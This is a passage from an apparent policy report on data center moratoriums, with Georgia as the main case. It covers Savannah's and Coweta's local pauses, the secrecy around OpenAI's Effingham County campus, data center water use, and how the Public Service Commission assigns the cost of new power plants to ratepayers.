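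### Savannah's narrower design

Savannah adopted its moratorium before any large developer had applied. The city's economic development authority said it had seen no interest from large-scale developers, according to Van Brimmer, although smaller operators had looked at turning empty buildings into server farms. *Savannah puts data centers on ice* (Magtoto, 2026) quotes Mayor Van Johnson as saying the question was "whether we're prepared for the proposals that will come tomorrow". Nearby Effingham County had no moratorium when OpenAI arrived. Its code allowed data centers "by right" on heavy industrial land, so the project needed no rezoning vote.

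The ordinance that Savannah put before its council is much more precise than either of the statewide bills from the 2026 session. It covers data centers of 10 MW or more, and it adds up the capacity of neighboring or related buildings so that a developer can't split one campus into several 9 MW pieces. The pause lasts 155 days. The council may extend it once, by up to 60 days, only if it finds that the required study is unfinished. The study must cover water, sewers, roads, noise, property values and tax revenue, among other things. Applications already on file keep their place in line until the pause ends.

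The ordinance also contradicts itself on the one kind of project Savannah had seen. It bans turning any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center "regardless of Electrical Capacity", but a few lines later it exempts data centers under 10 MW. This leaves it unclear whether a company could put a 5 MW server farm in an empty warehouse of that size.

Savannah's initial term runs until about the end of January 2027, so it is too early to know whether a firm deadline will produce rules faster than DeKalb's repeated extensions. The city had no large project waiting, so the pause has probably delayed very little so far. The same is probably true in Thomas and Decatur counties, which had no data center plans when they voted, according to *Georgia Moratoria*. In Liberty County, the county attorney said no data centers were under way when commissioners approved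 a 120-day pause, according to the Coastal Courier's *County approves 120-day moratorium on data centers* (2026), so that pause has probably delayed little as well.

### A project that outlasted its pause

Commissioners in Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, approved a $1 billion data center called Project Peach by a 3-2 vote. Plans for the far larger Project Sail followed almost at once, and residents began a petition against it. The board then voted unanimously for a 180-day moratorium to consult residents, study other counties and write an ordinance, according to SaportaReport, an Atlanta news site.

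The pause expired on November 3, 2025, six weeks before the board adopted permanent rules on December 16. On April 7, 2026, commissioners rezoned the Project Sail site from rural conservation to industrial use, again by 3-2, and attached 17 conditions.

The AI Now Institute cites Coweta's moratorium as a strong example for other places. As the board had promised, the county used the pause to study the issue and write rules, finishing within about seven months. Some residents expected the moratorium to stop Project Sail, but the county approved the project with conditions. The pause may have led to tougher conditions, but commissioners could have imposed conditions on a rezoning without one.

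The moratorium did not block the project, but voters still could. In January 2027 they will decide whether to overturn the rezoning and prohibit future data centers throughout the county, according to *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?* (White-Stevens, 2026). Warnock wrote in the July letter that Coweta would be only the third county in Georgia's history to hold a referendum of this kind.

### Do projects move next door?

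The main argument for a statewide rule is that a local pause sends developers to the next community. Warnock's letter says small rural communities negotiate alone with companies whose lawyers may be handling dozens of deals at once, and that this pits communities against one another. A county that demands quieter cooling equipment or a larger payment has to worry that its neighbor will ask for less. A statewide moratorium would prevent neighboring counties from undercutting it.

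Two Georgia cases come close to showing this, and in both the boundary that mattered was a city limit. Monroe County, north of Macon, adopted a moratorium in December 2025 after a backlash against very large proposals, including the Forsyth Technology Campus. The City of Forsyth has since annexed that project's site, according to the April inventory. A county's pause normally covers only land outside its cities, so Monroe's moratorium no longer applies to the project that helped prompt it, and the developer didn't have to change sites.

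Bulloch County also had a pause in force on August 18, 2026, when the city council in Statesboro, the county seat, approved a zoning change for a proposed data center while protesters stood outside. The Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave* (2026) reports that cities in Bulloch and three nearby counties were receiving inquiries from developers, some for the first time.

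Neither case proves that a pause drove a project elsewhere. The inventory gives no date for the Forsyth annexation, and the Statesboro developer may have preferred a city site from the start. The Herald suggests that OpenAI's Effingham announcement drew developers' attention to the region, which would explain the new inquiries even without a moratorium. Better evidence would be a record of where a particular developer applied after a county turned it away. The trackers don't provide this because they count governments rather than projects.

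Construction in Atlanta grew by more than half in the year to mid-2026, while the number of local pauses was rising, and *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (Hansen, 2026) still describes the area as the national leader. This growth doesn't show whether the pauses reduce construction, because a moratorium usually stops new applications, and the buildings now going up generally got their approvals earlier. LaGrange's pause, for example, excluded a project already planned on Pegasus Parkway. If local moratoriums are reducing construction, the drop should appear in projects that would have broken ground in 2027 or later.

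The city-limit cases show a weakness in county moratoriums, but a statewide halt is not the only remedy. A county and its cities could adopt matching pauses, as Cobb County and Marietta have roughly done. The legislature could also set minimum statewide standards and let each community decide whether to accept a data center that meets them. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Route Fifty that local communities are best placed to weigh the tradeoffs. A statewide moratorium would take that choice away from a poor county that wants the tax revenue, even if its residents supported the project.

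If developers will cross a county line to avoid a pause, they may also cross into Alabama or South Carolina, much as T5's chief executive warned. A statewide pause would stop Georgia communities from undercutting one another, but it could give neighboring states more incentive to undercut Georgia. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's request for a pause in five states at once makes more sense given that risk.

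### Lawsuits over local moratoriums

Moratoriums in Hill County, Texas; Chatham County, North Carolina; and Imperial County, California have all led to lawsuits. Hill County rescinded its moratorium after two weeks, before a court could fully decide whether the county had the power to impose it, so the episode is more useful as a warning about the cost of defending a pause than as a precedent. Rulings from courts in these states wouldn't bind Georgia courts, and counties' powers over land differ greatly from state to state.

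Jones County, Georgia, adopted new data center zoning rules in September 2025 but had to rescind them because it had not given the public notice required by state zoning law. It adopted a moratorium while it restarted the process. Meanwhile, a developer withdrew a request to rezone more than 600 acres after residents objected, so public opposition affected that project more than the county's defective rules did.

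Savannah's lawyers clearly expected a legal challenge. The ordinance cites *Carson v. Brown*, the Forsyth County case in which the Georgia courts upheld a moratorium, and disclaims any attempt to regulate electric utilities, since doing so could conflict with the PSC's authority. An owner can seek an exception but must offer strong proof on several points, including that the pause has destroyed all economically viable use of the land. Few owners could show that, since a warehouse would still be legal on the same site. The clause seems intended mostly to help the city defend against claims that it took property without compensation.

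### New York's pause

New York is the first state to halt data center permits statewide. Its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. The vote was 44-16 in the Senate and 102-39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed a narrower pause through Executive Order 62 on July 14. The comparison below draws on Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

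| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What stops | State permits for new large data centers | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental department |
| How long | One year | Until a state study is finished |
| Who does the study | Department of Environmental Conservation | Department of Public Service |

A 30 MW data center would have had to wait under the bill but can go ahead under the order. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, so a hospital's server building would not have to wait, as it would have under Georgia's bills.

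New York's order has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner points out, although people usually call it a one-year pause and the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* gives the length as "up to one year". The order lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a broad study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, so a delay in the study would extend the pause.

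Hochul's order, like the chapter's proposal, ends when a condition is met. One New York agency, which answers to the governor, can meet that condition by finishing one document, but the chapter's guardrails need action from several bodies. New York can also resume permits before anyone has turned the study's findings into binding rules.

Estimates of the effect are still rough. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, but projects halted for a year may still be built. McGuireWoods cites an estimate by the research group Data Center Watch that local restrictions have blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects nationally, but that total does not separate blocked projects from delayed ones.

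Business groups immediately warned that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Hochul answered that the state needed time to develop a regulatory framework. The order also did not satisfy everyone who wanted stricter rules. Nearly two weeks later, Democratic lawmakers and environmental groups were still pressing for data center legislation (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*).

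New York could eventually provide a good test of whether projects leave a state that pauses. In May 2026 developers had nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to its grid, more than 8 of which were added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). If many of those developers withdraw and file similar projects in neighboring states, the industry's warning will look much stronger. But the order is less than five months old, and on Hochul's schedule the study will not be finished until about July 2027. Even then, researchers would have to separate projects that left because of the pause from speculative ones that nobody was going to build.

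### Maine, Texas and Pennsylvania

Maine nearly enacted a pause before New York did. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. In April, Axios expected Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, to sign the bill, but she vetoed it. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a New York policy research center, listed it as vetoed in its June review of state proposals. Because the pause never took effect, Maine provides no evidence of how a moratorium affects construction. The veto is still relevant to interpreting Georgia's election results, because it shows that a governor from the party more closely associated with these pauses won't necessarily sign one.

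An August 2026 order in Texas halts new grid connections pending an audit. Like a PSC limit on new supply in Georgia, this kind of order still lets developers build and generate their own power. If it pushed them toward on-site gas plants, it would work against the chapter's clean energy and air guardrails.

Pennsylvania set conditions for data centers, including what developers offer host communities, without halting them. It is a useful comparison for Georgia because the chapter's case depends on the claim that regulation won't happen unless construction stops first. That claim becomes harder to defend if Pennsylvania's conditions hold up and developers accept them. If developers can ignore the conditions without penalty, the chapter's demand for enforceable agreements will look well founded. Pennsylvania also borders New York, so projects displaced by Hochul's order may move there.

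### The federal bills

A national moratorium would remove the problem of state borders. More than 200 environmental groups have called for one, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The institute wants any federal law to state that it does not override stricter state and local rules. Without such a clause, the law could limit what Georgia and its counties may demand once construction resumes.

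Congress has not passed the Sanders bill or the Ocasio-Cortez companion. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' gains in November may help the bills get a hearing, but President Trump would still have to sign a bill or Congress would have to override his veto. In August he told a White House audience that he "would absolutely want" a big data center if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at one.

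## Secrecy, disclosure and water use

A moratorium helps most when residents learn of a data center before officials approve it, which often doesn't happen in Georgia. The chapter's transparency guardrail would ban non-disclosure agreements and secret contracts and require public reports once a data center is running.

### How a project usually moves forward

A developer usually starts by securing land, often through an option, a paid right to buy a parcel later at an agreed price. If the site can't get power or zoning approval, the developer loses only the option fee. The developer or the utility then approaches the local development authority under a code name, and the authority signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Brandt Herndon, chief executive of Effingham County's authority, says in the Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* that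 about 75% of the companies it works with require one. The practice is common outside Georgia too. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), residents of a Louisiana parish complain that NDAs hid talks over a 300-acre site.

The authority negotiates property tax terms while the developer works on land and power. If the zoning doesn't allow a data center, the developer must request a rezoning, which requires a public hearing. For the largest projects, the local government also files a Development of Regional Impact (DRI) form, which starts the state's advisory review. Residents usually first learn of a project from one of these filings, after months of private talks.

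People may not learn who is behind a project even after it becomes public. LaGrange's "Project Pegasus" became public in early 2024, but Google did not identify itself as the prospective owner until April 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What is Georgia's Project Pegasus?* (2026).

### Project Camellia

Project Camellia, OpenAI's $20 billion, 3,200 MW campus in Effingham County, needed no rezoning because local officials had made the key land decisions before OpenAI became involved. The development authority bought the land in 2006. In 2016, its board voted 7-1 to make Broe Real Estate Group and OmniTRAX the master developer of nearly 2,600 acres and let them sign contracts on the authority's behalf.

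County commissioners added data centers to the uses allowed on light industrial land in January 2025 and on heavy industrial land in April. The county had begun updating its code in 2024 because its old rules were too simple for a fast-growing area, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026). County manager Tim Callanan told the Effingham Herald that staff had used a fairly standard list of uses and that nobody had asked for data centers. But the change removed the hearing where residents would normally have learned of the project.

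The dates below come mainly from The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026), which drew on more than 150 pages of records.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Georgia Power pitched data centers at the commissioners' retreat, then arranged OpenAI's first meeting with the development authority on October 30 | The utility, OpenAI and the authority |
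| January–February 2026 | Callanan joined the talks, and other key officials, including the school superintendent, learned of them | A small group of local officials |
| April 21 | Herndon reportedly told a town hall that the authority was not actively considering a data center | Residents heard a denial |
| May 6 | OpenAI and Georgia Power met Governor Kemp | State officials too |
| July 13 | OpenAI released Herndon from his NDA | No public announcement yet |
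| July 21 | The authority unanimously approved the deal, including a 15-year property tax break | Three OpenAI delegates attended, but no one from the general public |
| July 22 | OpenAI and the county announced the project, and the county filed the DRI form | The public |
| August 26 | The PSC approved the power contract, and the regional commission released its final DRI report | The public, though the contract was secret |
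| November 17 | County commissioners approved the preliminary site plan | The public, at an open meeting |

The July 21 agenda listed the project as "Project Gateway", a name that would have meant nothing to most residents. OpenAI chose the meeting date, a Tuesday two days before the authority's usual meeting. The authority emailed seven people three business days ahead and posted a notice on its building but not on its website.

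The Current points out that Georgia law requires seven days' notice for regular meetings and a notice on the agency's website. The law allows as little as 24 hours' notice for a specially called meeting, so the authority may have given enough warning if a court treats this meeting as specially called, but that would not excuse the missing web notice. Herndon said the board's meetings are open, as state law requires, and that few people attend any of them.

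Opponents have filed three lawsuits. In the first, three residents allege that the county skipped required procedures when it changed the zoning, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). Their claim could matter more than the dispute over notice, because a developer's vested right generally depends on a valid permit. If a judge struck down the zoning change, OpenAI might have to seek a rezoning in public.

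A second suit, filed in September, asks a judge to void key parts of the deal, as Lee (2026) reported in *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center*. In late October, plaintiffs sought a ruling without a trial on claims that the authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026). The third suit, filed in November, alleges conspiracy and racketeering.

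Public pressure has changed the design of OpenAI's planned data center on the Georgia coast but has not stopped the project. *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended a 20-foot earth berm and a planted buffer meant to dampen sound. The site plan was the second of three reviews, and a more detailed development plan comes next. OpenAI expects to begin construction in early 2027.

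At the same November meeting, commissioners postponed a moratorium on future data centers until January. They also scheduled a December 3 vote on making data centers a conditional use, which would require a public review of each new proposal. Neither measure was aimed at Project Camellia.

### Reasons for keeping a project secret

Officials' main defense of secrecy is that a county that insists on openness will lose projects to one that doesn't. Herndon said development authorities in every state sign NDAs. Commissioner Roger Burdette, whose district includes the site, told residents in July that "we didn't want to scare them away", according to The Current's *As Effingham County data center plan advances, next step is state evaluation* (2026).

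Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Landowners may raise their prices if they know a trillion-dollar company is buying, and competitors could learn where a company plans to expand. A company may also look at many sites and build on only a few, so announcing each one could alarm communities unnecessarily.

Most of these reasons no longer apply once construction begins. Concern about land prices largely ends when the land is under contract, and in Effingham the land agreement moved forward in March, four months before the announcement. Bargaining over taxes is a reason to keep offers private until there is a draft deal, but not to withhold the draft until after the vote. Neither reason justifies keeping a data center's water use secret after it opens.

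Eric Johnson, a member of the authority, gave a different reason. According to The Current, he said "You can't have a public negotiation" and added that residents would have rejected a data center because of misinformation. Even if he was right about the misinformation, he was arguing for deciding without residents' consent rather than for protecting a trade secret. Senator Warnock called the attitude "the height of arrogance".

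OpenAI presented the project as a model of early engagement. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios in *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) that companies win approval only by "doing right by these communities". But the authority had approved the deal before OpenAI held its first open house. Burdette later conceded at an August 29 work session that he "was wrong" and "should have put this out", according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center*.

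Burdette and several other officials kept quiet even though they had not signed NDAs. The chapter's ban would have allowed Herndon to speak, but it would not have required anyone to do so.

The ban would also leave Georgia's Open Records Act unchanged. The act lets economic development officials withhold documents about a large project until the company makes a binding commitment. It also protects trade secrets that a company must submit to an agency, if the company identifies them in an affidavit. These exemptions apply with or without an NDA, so a resident who guessed what "Project Gateway" was and requested the file in June might still have received nothing.

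A rule requiring officials to publish a project's size, location, and expected water and power use at least 30 days before any vote would address the problem more directly. It could still let a company withhold its name for a while. This is possible because a project can be made public without naming the company, as in LaGrange, where residents knew about the $8 billion project for two years without knowing that Google was behind it.

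### What Georgia makes data centers report

Georgia's existing requirements fall short of the public reports the chapter wants, because they mostly cover forecasts, or only some facilities.

The DRI form has fields for expected water and power demand. Both were blank on Effingham's form, which was filed within hours of the announcement. Callanan said the county could not have started that planning earlier because it had no agreement with OpenAI. But The Current found that forms filed the same week for data centers in Troup and Clayton counties included daily water demand. The Effingham project had been under discussion for nearly nine months by then, so OpenAI could probably have given at least a rough estimate.

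Forms can also go out of date. WSB-TV reported that 19 plaintiffs in Coweta County say a data center's developer should have gone back to the state after changing its plans, while the county said no new filing was necessary. The state can also suspend the process, as it did for data centers in July 2025. Chris Manganiello, water policy director of the nonprofit Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, told Rough Draft Atlanta (2025) that the suspension would leave local planners "flying blind".

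Georgia also requires a permit from the Environmental Protection Division to withdraw more than 100,000 gallons a day from a river or aquifer, according to Compute Law Blog. The requirement doesn't apply to many data centers because they buy their cooling water from a public utility, as Ren (2026) notes in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*. The utility holds the permit, and its total withdrawal doesn't show how much water went to any one customer.

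Electricity use is even harder for the public to see. Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI is entirely redacted. A spokesman for the utility told the Effingham Herald (*OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*) that it doesn't share any customer's information and that disclosure would hurt its competitiveness and eventually its ratepayers. That argument is reasonable for prices but weaker for a data center's annual electricity use, which reveals much less about the terms of a deal.

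House Bill 528, the failed disclosure bill that the chapter supported, would have covered a data center's expected economic impact and its electricity and water use. The chapter's October demand omits economic impact and adds air emissions, which it had asked the state to track for each project in 2025.

OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) goes further than Georgia requires by committing the company to an annual public audit, in which an independent firm would check whether the project is keeping its promises. The document doesn't specify what the auditor must measure, and the pledge covers only one site. A state rule would apply to companies that make no such promise.

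### How data centers use water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. In an evaporative system, warm water from the building flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The minerals stay behind and build up, so the operator regularly drains some of the water to the sewer and adds fresh water.

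Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 1 MW of heat around the clock by evaporation alone would take about 9,500 gallons a day. At that rate, a campus as large as Project Camellia would evaporate about 30 million gallons a day at full power. Real systems use somewhat less because some heat leaves as warm air and cool weather reduces the need for evaporation.

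Evaporative cooling remains popular because it saves electricity. Most large water-cooled data centers use it, according to the UGA CAES Field Report's *How data centers impact surface and ground waters*.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same water past the servers. The name can be misleading because the loop still has to release its heat. If it does so through an evaporative tower, the data center can use a great deal of water even though the loop itself loses almost none. With dry cooling, fans blow outdoor air across sealed pipes, as in a car radiator, and little water is lost.

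OpenAI says Project Camellia will use a closed loop with dry cooling and no evaporative towers, according to The Current's *How much water will Effingham's OpenAI data center need?* (2026). A company spokesman could not say how much water the loop would need for filling or topping up.

Newer designs can use much less water, as the industry claims. A presentation hosted by the University of Kansas describes a speculative project in the Atlanta area that first requested 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling. After switching to a closed loop, the developer cut the request to 390,000 gallons a day, about 96% less. That would still supply roughly 1,900 households, so "closed loop" does not always mean the minimal use that OpenAI promises.

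### Georgia's supply during the drought

Google's data center in Douglas County takes in about 1.2 million gallons of drinking-quality water a day and consumes about 965,000, according to Citizen Portal's machine-generated summary of testimony by Manganiello. Consumed water doesn't return to the local system, mostly because it evaporates. The remaining fifth goes back, usually as wastewater.

A local water utility has to treat and deliver the full 1.2 million gallons, even if some of it later returns through the sewer. Communities downstream are more concerned about the 965,000 gallons that do not return to the river. Manganiello told the subcommittee that the Chattahoochee serves roughly 5 million people and that proposed data centers could consume billions of gallons a year.

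The 2026 drought left less water for new users. In *Senator Warnock to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Data Centers*, Warnock (2026) wrote that all Georgians had experienced severe to exceptional drought earlier in the year, for the first time on record. He also cited a data center's request for 9 million gallons a day, enough for nearly 44,000 households. At the same rate, Google's intake would supply about 5,900 households.

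Whether a community can spare that much depends on its treatment capacity and its demand on the hottest days. Suppose a county can treat 12 million gallons a day and its customers use 10 million during a dry summer. The remaining 2 million would be far too little for the 9-million-gallon project. A data center like Google's would take 60% of that spare capacity, and the revised closed-loop project would take about 20%. If drought also lowered the county's river or reservoir, it might have nothing to spare.

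Effingham is building a plant to treat Savannah River water, which should expand its supply. But residents can't tell how much of the new capacity the project might need without a figure for its water demand.

### Checking the low-water claim

Reliable meters could settle much of this dispute. Each data center would need meters on every source of incoming water, including wells and recycled wastewater, and on its discharge to the sewer. Subtracting the discharge from the intake gives a good estimate of consumption. A separate meter on the pipe that refills the cooling loop would show whether the loop loses more water than the company said it would.

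The reports should give monthly totals and the highest single-day use, because an annual average can hide heavy use in August. The chapter's demand doesn't specify this, so a law that required only one yearly figure would satisfy it. A water utility would learn little from that figure about the days that strain its system.

OpenAI says the campus's ongoing water use will be similar to that of an office building with the same number of employees, a promise that would be fairly easy to test. The company expects about 400 permanent jobs, so if each worker accounts for 15 gallons a day, the campus would use about 6,000 gallons a day. A daily meter reading of 20,000 gallons might reflect visitors or maintenance, but steady readings of 500,000 would mean OpenAI had broken its promise.

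On-site meters would not measure the water used to generate a data center's electricity. Many power plants boil water to drive a turbine, then evaporate more water to cool the steam. A gas plant with a steam turbine and cooling towers typically evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. Supplying 3,200 MW continuously from such plants would consume about 15 million gallons a day, while solar panels would need very little.

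Some of that water could come from the same area. Georgia Power is seeking permits to expand Plant McIntosh, a gas plant in Effingham County, partly to serve large new customers. Dry cooling would slightly increase water use at power plants because it usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot days. It would still save far more water at the data center than it added at the power plants.

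### Sediment and runoff

Construction can harm local water even if the finished data center uses almost none. Clearing a large site exposes soil, and heavy rain can wash it into streams. The sediment buries the gravel where fish and insects live and makes river water harder to treat for drinking. Builders limit the damage with silt fences, settling ponds and quick replanting, but these need regular inspection and can fail in a storm.

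Runoff continues after construction ends. Buildings, pavement and other hard surfaces would cover about 65% of the Project Camellia site, according to the final DRI report. Savannah Riverkeeper warned that this could substantially increase stormwater runoff and carry pollutants into nearby waterways. The regional commission advised the county to study the drainage system and flood risk. Its advice isn't binding, but the county's development plan review will cover wetlands, stormwater and land-disturbance permits.

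Some residents also fear for their wells. At the August work session, Rincon attorney Kenny Lak objected to placing large batteries above an area where rain refills the aquifer. The Coweta plaintiffs say blasting through bedrock will damage their wells and homes. Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation* lists brown water and contaminated sources among the claims in lawsuits around the country, but allegations don't prove that data centers caused the damage. Testing wells before, during and after construction would give both sides better evidence.

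A warehouse or subdivision that clears as much land as a data center poses about the same sediment risk, so stricter erosion rules for all large construction sites would address the problem better than pausing only data centers.

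## Who pays for the new power supply

The chapter and Georgia's regulators both say data centers should pay their full cost of service. They disagree about whether Georgia's current rules achieve that, which depends on how a regulated utility recovers its costs.

### How the cost of a plant reaches a bill

Georgia Power needs a certificate from the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) before it builds a power plant or signs a long-term contract to buy someone else's power. State law requires commissioners to grant one if they find that customers will need the plant for an economical and reliable supply, according to the PSC's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*. The decision therefore depends heavily on a forecast of demand several years ahead.

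Once the plant is running, its cost enters the rate base, which is the total the utility has invested and not yet recovered from customers. Each year customers pay depreciation, which is part of the plant's original cost, and an allowed return on the part not yet recovered. The return covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. If $2 billion of a plant's cost were still in the rate base and the allowed return were 7%, customers would pay $140 million that year on top of depreciation. They also pay for staff, maintenance and taxes, and for fuel through a separate charge.

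Over decades, the return can exceed the cost of building the plant. Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn (2025) estimated in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the lives of new plants and batteries that cost Georgia Power about $20 billion. Newsome is the PSC's director of utility finance, and the other two are consultants to its staff. The return also gives a utility a reason to build, because a larger rate base earns a larger profit.

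In a rate case, the PSC adds up these costs and divides them among rate classes. According to NRDC, the environmental group that led the August objection to OpenAI's contract, Georgia uses a formula called 12 coincident peak. The formula averages each class's share of demand during the system's busiest hour in each of 12 months. If households account for half of the demand in those hours, they pay half the cost of generation.

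### How costs can shift to households

Households can end up paying if a utility builds a plant for data centers that never arrive, because the plant stays in the rate base and fewer customers share its cost. Georgia Power's forecasts have changed quickly enough to make this a real risk. In 2022 the utility expected to need 400 MW of new generation over seven years, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025). Its estimate rose to 6,600 MW by 2023 and 8,500 MW by 2025. In November 2025, the commission's staff testified that large projects were arriving more slowly than the utility had forecast, mainly because data centers had scaled back or canceled.

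Costs can also shift when a data center leaves before customers have finished paying for the power plant built to serve it. Suppose Georgia Power builds a $2.5 billion plant for one data center and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years, or $62.5 million a year. If the data center leaves when its contract ends after 15 years, it will have paid $937.5 million. Georgia Power will still have to recover the other $1.56 billion, plus any return on its investment. A 20-year contract, the minimum that NRDC and its allies recommend, would leave $1.25 billion.

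The customer in this example hasn't broken its contract, so an early-exit fee wouldn't help. Other customers lose nothing if a new factory or data center needs the plant's output and pays as much for it. But if AI companies all cut back in the same few years, the utility may struggle to find other buyers for the power.

The allocation formula can shift costs even if every data center arrives and stays. Suppose a utility has 16,000 MW of demand in its busiest hours, half of it from households, and generating costs of $5 billion a year. Households pay $2.5 billion. A data center then adds 3,200 MW, which reduces the households' share of demand from 50% to 41.7%. The effect on them depends on what the new plants cost:

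| Yearly cost of the new plants | Total generating cost | Households pay | Change for households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.33 billion | $167 million less |
| $1 billion | $6 billion | $2.5 billion | None |
| $2 billion | $7 billion | $2.92 billion | $417 million more |

At $1 billion, the new plants cost as much per megawatt as the old ones, so household bills stay the same. Data centers lower other customers' bills if new supply costs less than the existing system and raise them if it costs more. Recent prices suggest it will cost more. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy cites its expert's testimony that the cost of building Georgia Power's planned gas plants more than doubled after the utility first analyzed them.

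However, a utility can sign a contract that charges a data center more than its share under the formula, and Georgia's large load rules rely on such contracts.

### The 2025 large load rules

In December 2024, Georgia Power (2024) asked the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) for new rules because projects in its pipeline were far larger than past customers. Commissioners approved the rules unanimously on January 23, 2025, in the PSC's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company’s Rules and Regulations*. The rules cover new customers that expect to use 100 MW or more on one site or adjoining sites. Georgia Power may require these customers to sign longer contracts, pay a minimum bill and post financial security. In its announcement, the PSC (2025) said contracts could run for 15 years instead of five.

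Under the rules, Georgia Power "may require" the extra terms when it "deems it appropriate" for recovering its costs. The PSC ordered the utility to use this discretion to protect existing customers from "any of the costs" of adding large ones, but it did not set a minimum contract length or a formula for the minimum bill. A 90 MW data center is too small for the rules to apply.

Under the Georgia Public Service Commission's April 2025 *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations*, a large customer pays its regular bill or its minimum bill each month, whichever is higher. Suppose a data center's regular bill is $20 million a month and its minimum is $16 million. If it halves its power use and its regular bill falls to $10 million, it still pays $16 million. If it cancels the contract, it owes $16 million for every remaining month.

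The PSC can later raise the regular rates, but it can't raise a minimum bill that a customer has already agreed to. Estimating the plant's cost accurately at signing is therefore very important, but the PSC's staff had trouble checking the estimate. Georgia Power gave them a framework for setting minimum bills but not a calculation they could reproduce. The staff called the approach reasonable in concept and reserved the right to object to particular contracts.

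Georgia Power must file each contract at least 30 days before signing it. If the commission's staff raise no objection within 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If they do object, it still takes effect unless the commissioners act within another 30 days. Data centers get a quick answer, but elected commissioners can let a multibillion-dollar contract take effect without voting on it.

### The December 2025 approval

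Georgia Power asked in July 2025 to add nearly 10,000 MW of gas plants, batteries and purchased power. About 80% of it would serve new large customers such as data centers, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2026). The PSC's staff thought the utility was asking for too much too soon. They recommended basing the decision on contracts that customers had already signed:

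| Staff recommendation, November 2025 | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Approve now | 3,125 MW |
| Approve only as more large customers sign contracts | 4,298 MW |
| Reject | 2,463 MW |

The plan from the Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) staff would have cost about $760 million in 2031, compared with $3.4 billion for Georgia Power's full request, according to a correction the staff filed later that month. The staff testified that without signed contracts there was "no guarantee those costs will not be passed on to existing customers" (Now Georgia, *PSC staff tells commission Georgia Power’s request for new capacity could cost*).

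On December 10, the staff and Georgia Power settled. The staff accepted all of the new capacity, and in return the company agreed to a financial backstop for 2029 through 2031. Robert Trokey, who runs the PSC's electric unit, testified that the settlement addressed the staff's main concern, protecting customers from a speculative forecast. The commissioners adopted the settlement unanimously nine days later. Sierra Club and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had asked to delay the decision until January, but the PSC's chairman, Jason Shaw, refused.

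The backstop works through the next rate case, which Georgia Power must file in July 2028. The company must assume that large customers will bring in at least a set amount of revenue in each of the three years. The more revenue they bring in, the less everyone else pays. If the rates assumed $1 billion from large customers and only $700 million arrived, Georgia Power would absorb the $300 million shortfall. Shaw said after the vote that the deal would "shift the downside and the risk over to the company", according to Newsday.

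This is a real concession, but it covers only three years. The new gas plants are due to open in 2029 and 2030 and are expected to last 45 years, so customers could still be paying for them in the 2070s. The settlement does not require Georgia Power to assume a minimum amount of revenue from 2032 on.

The settlement's other cost controls are useful but limited. If the PSC considers refusing to let the company recover some costs, it will examine each project separately. Georgia Power had wanted to use savings on one project to offset overruns on another, which the staff opposed. The company also can't ask the PSC to approve a higher cost for a project until six months before the project is due to open. Trokey argued that waiting would give the PSC better information about demand. But by then the utility will have spent most of the money, and commissioners may find it hard to reject the cost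 of a nearly finished plant.

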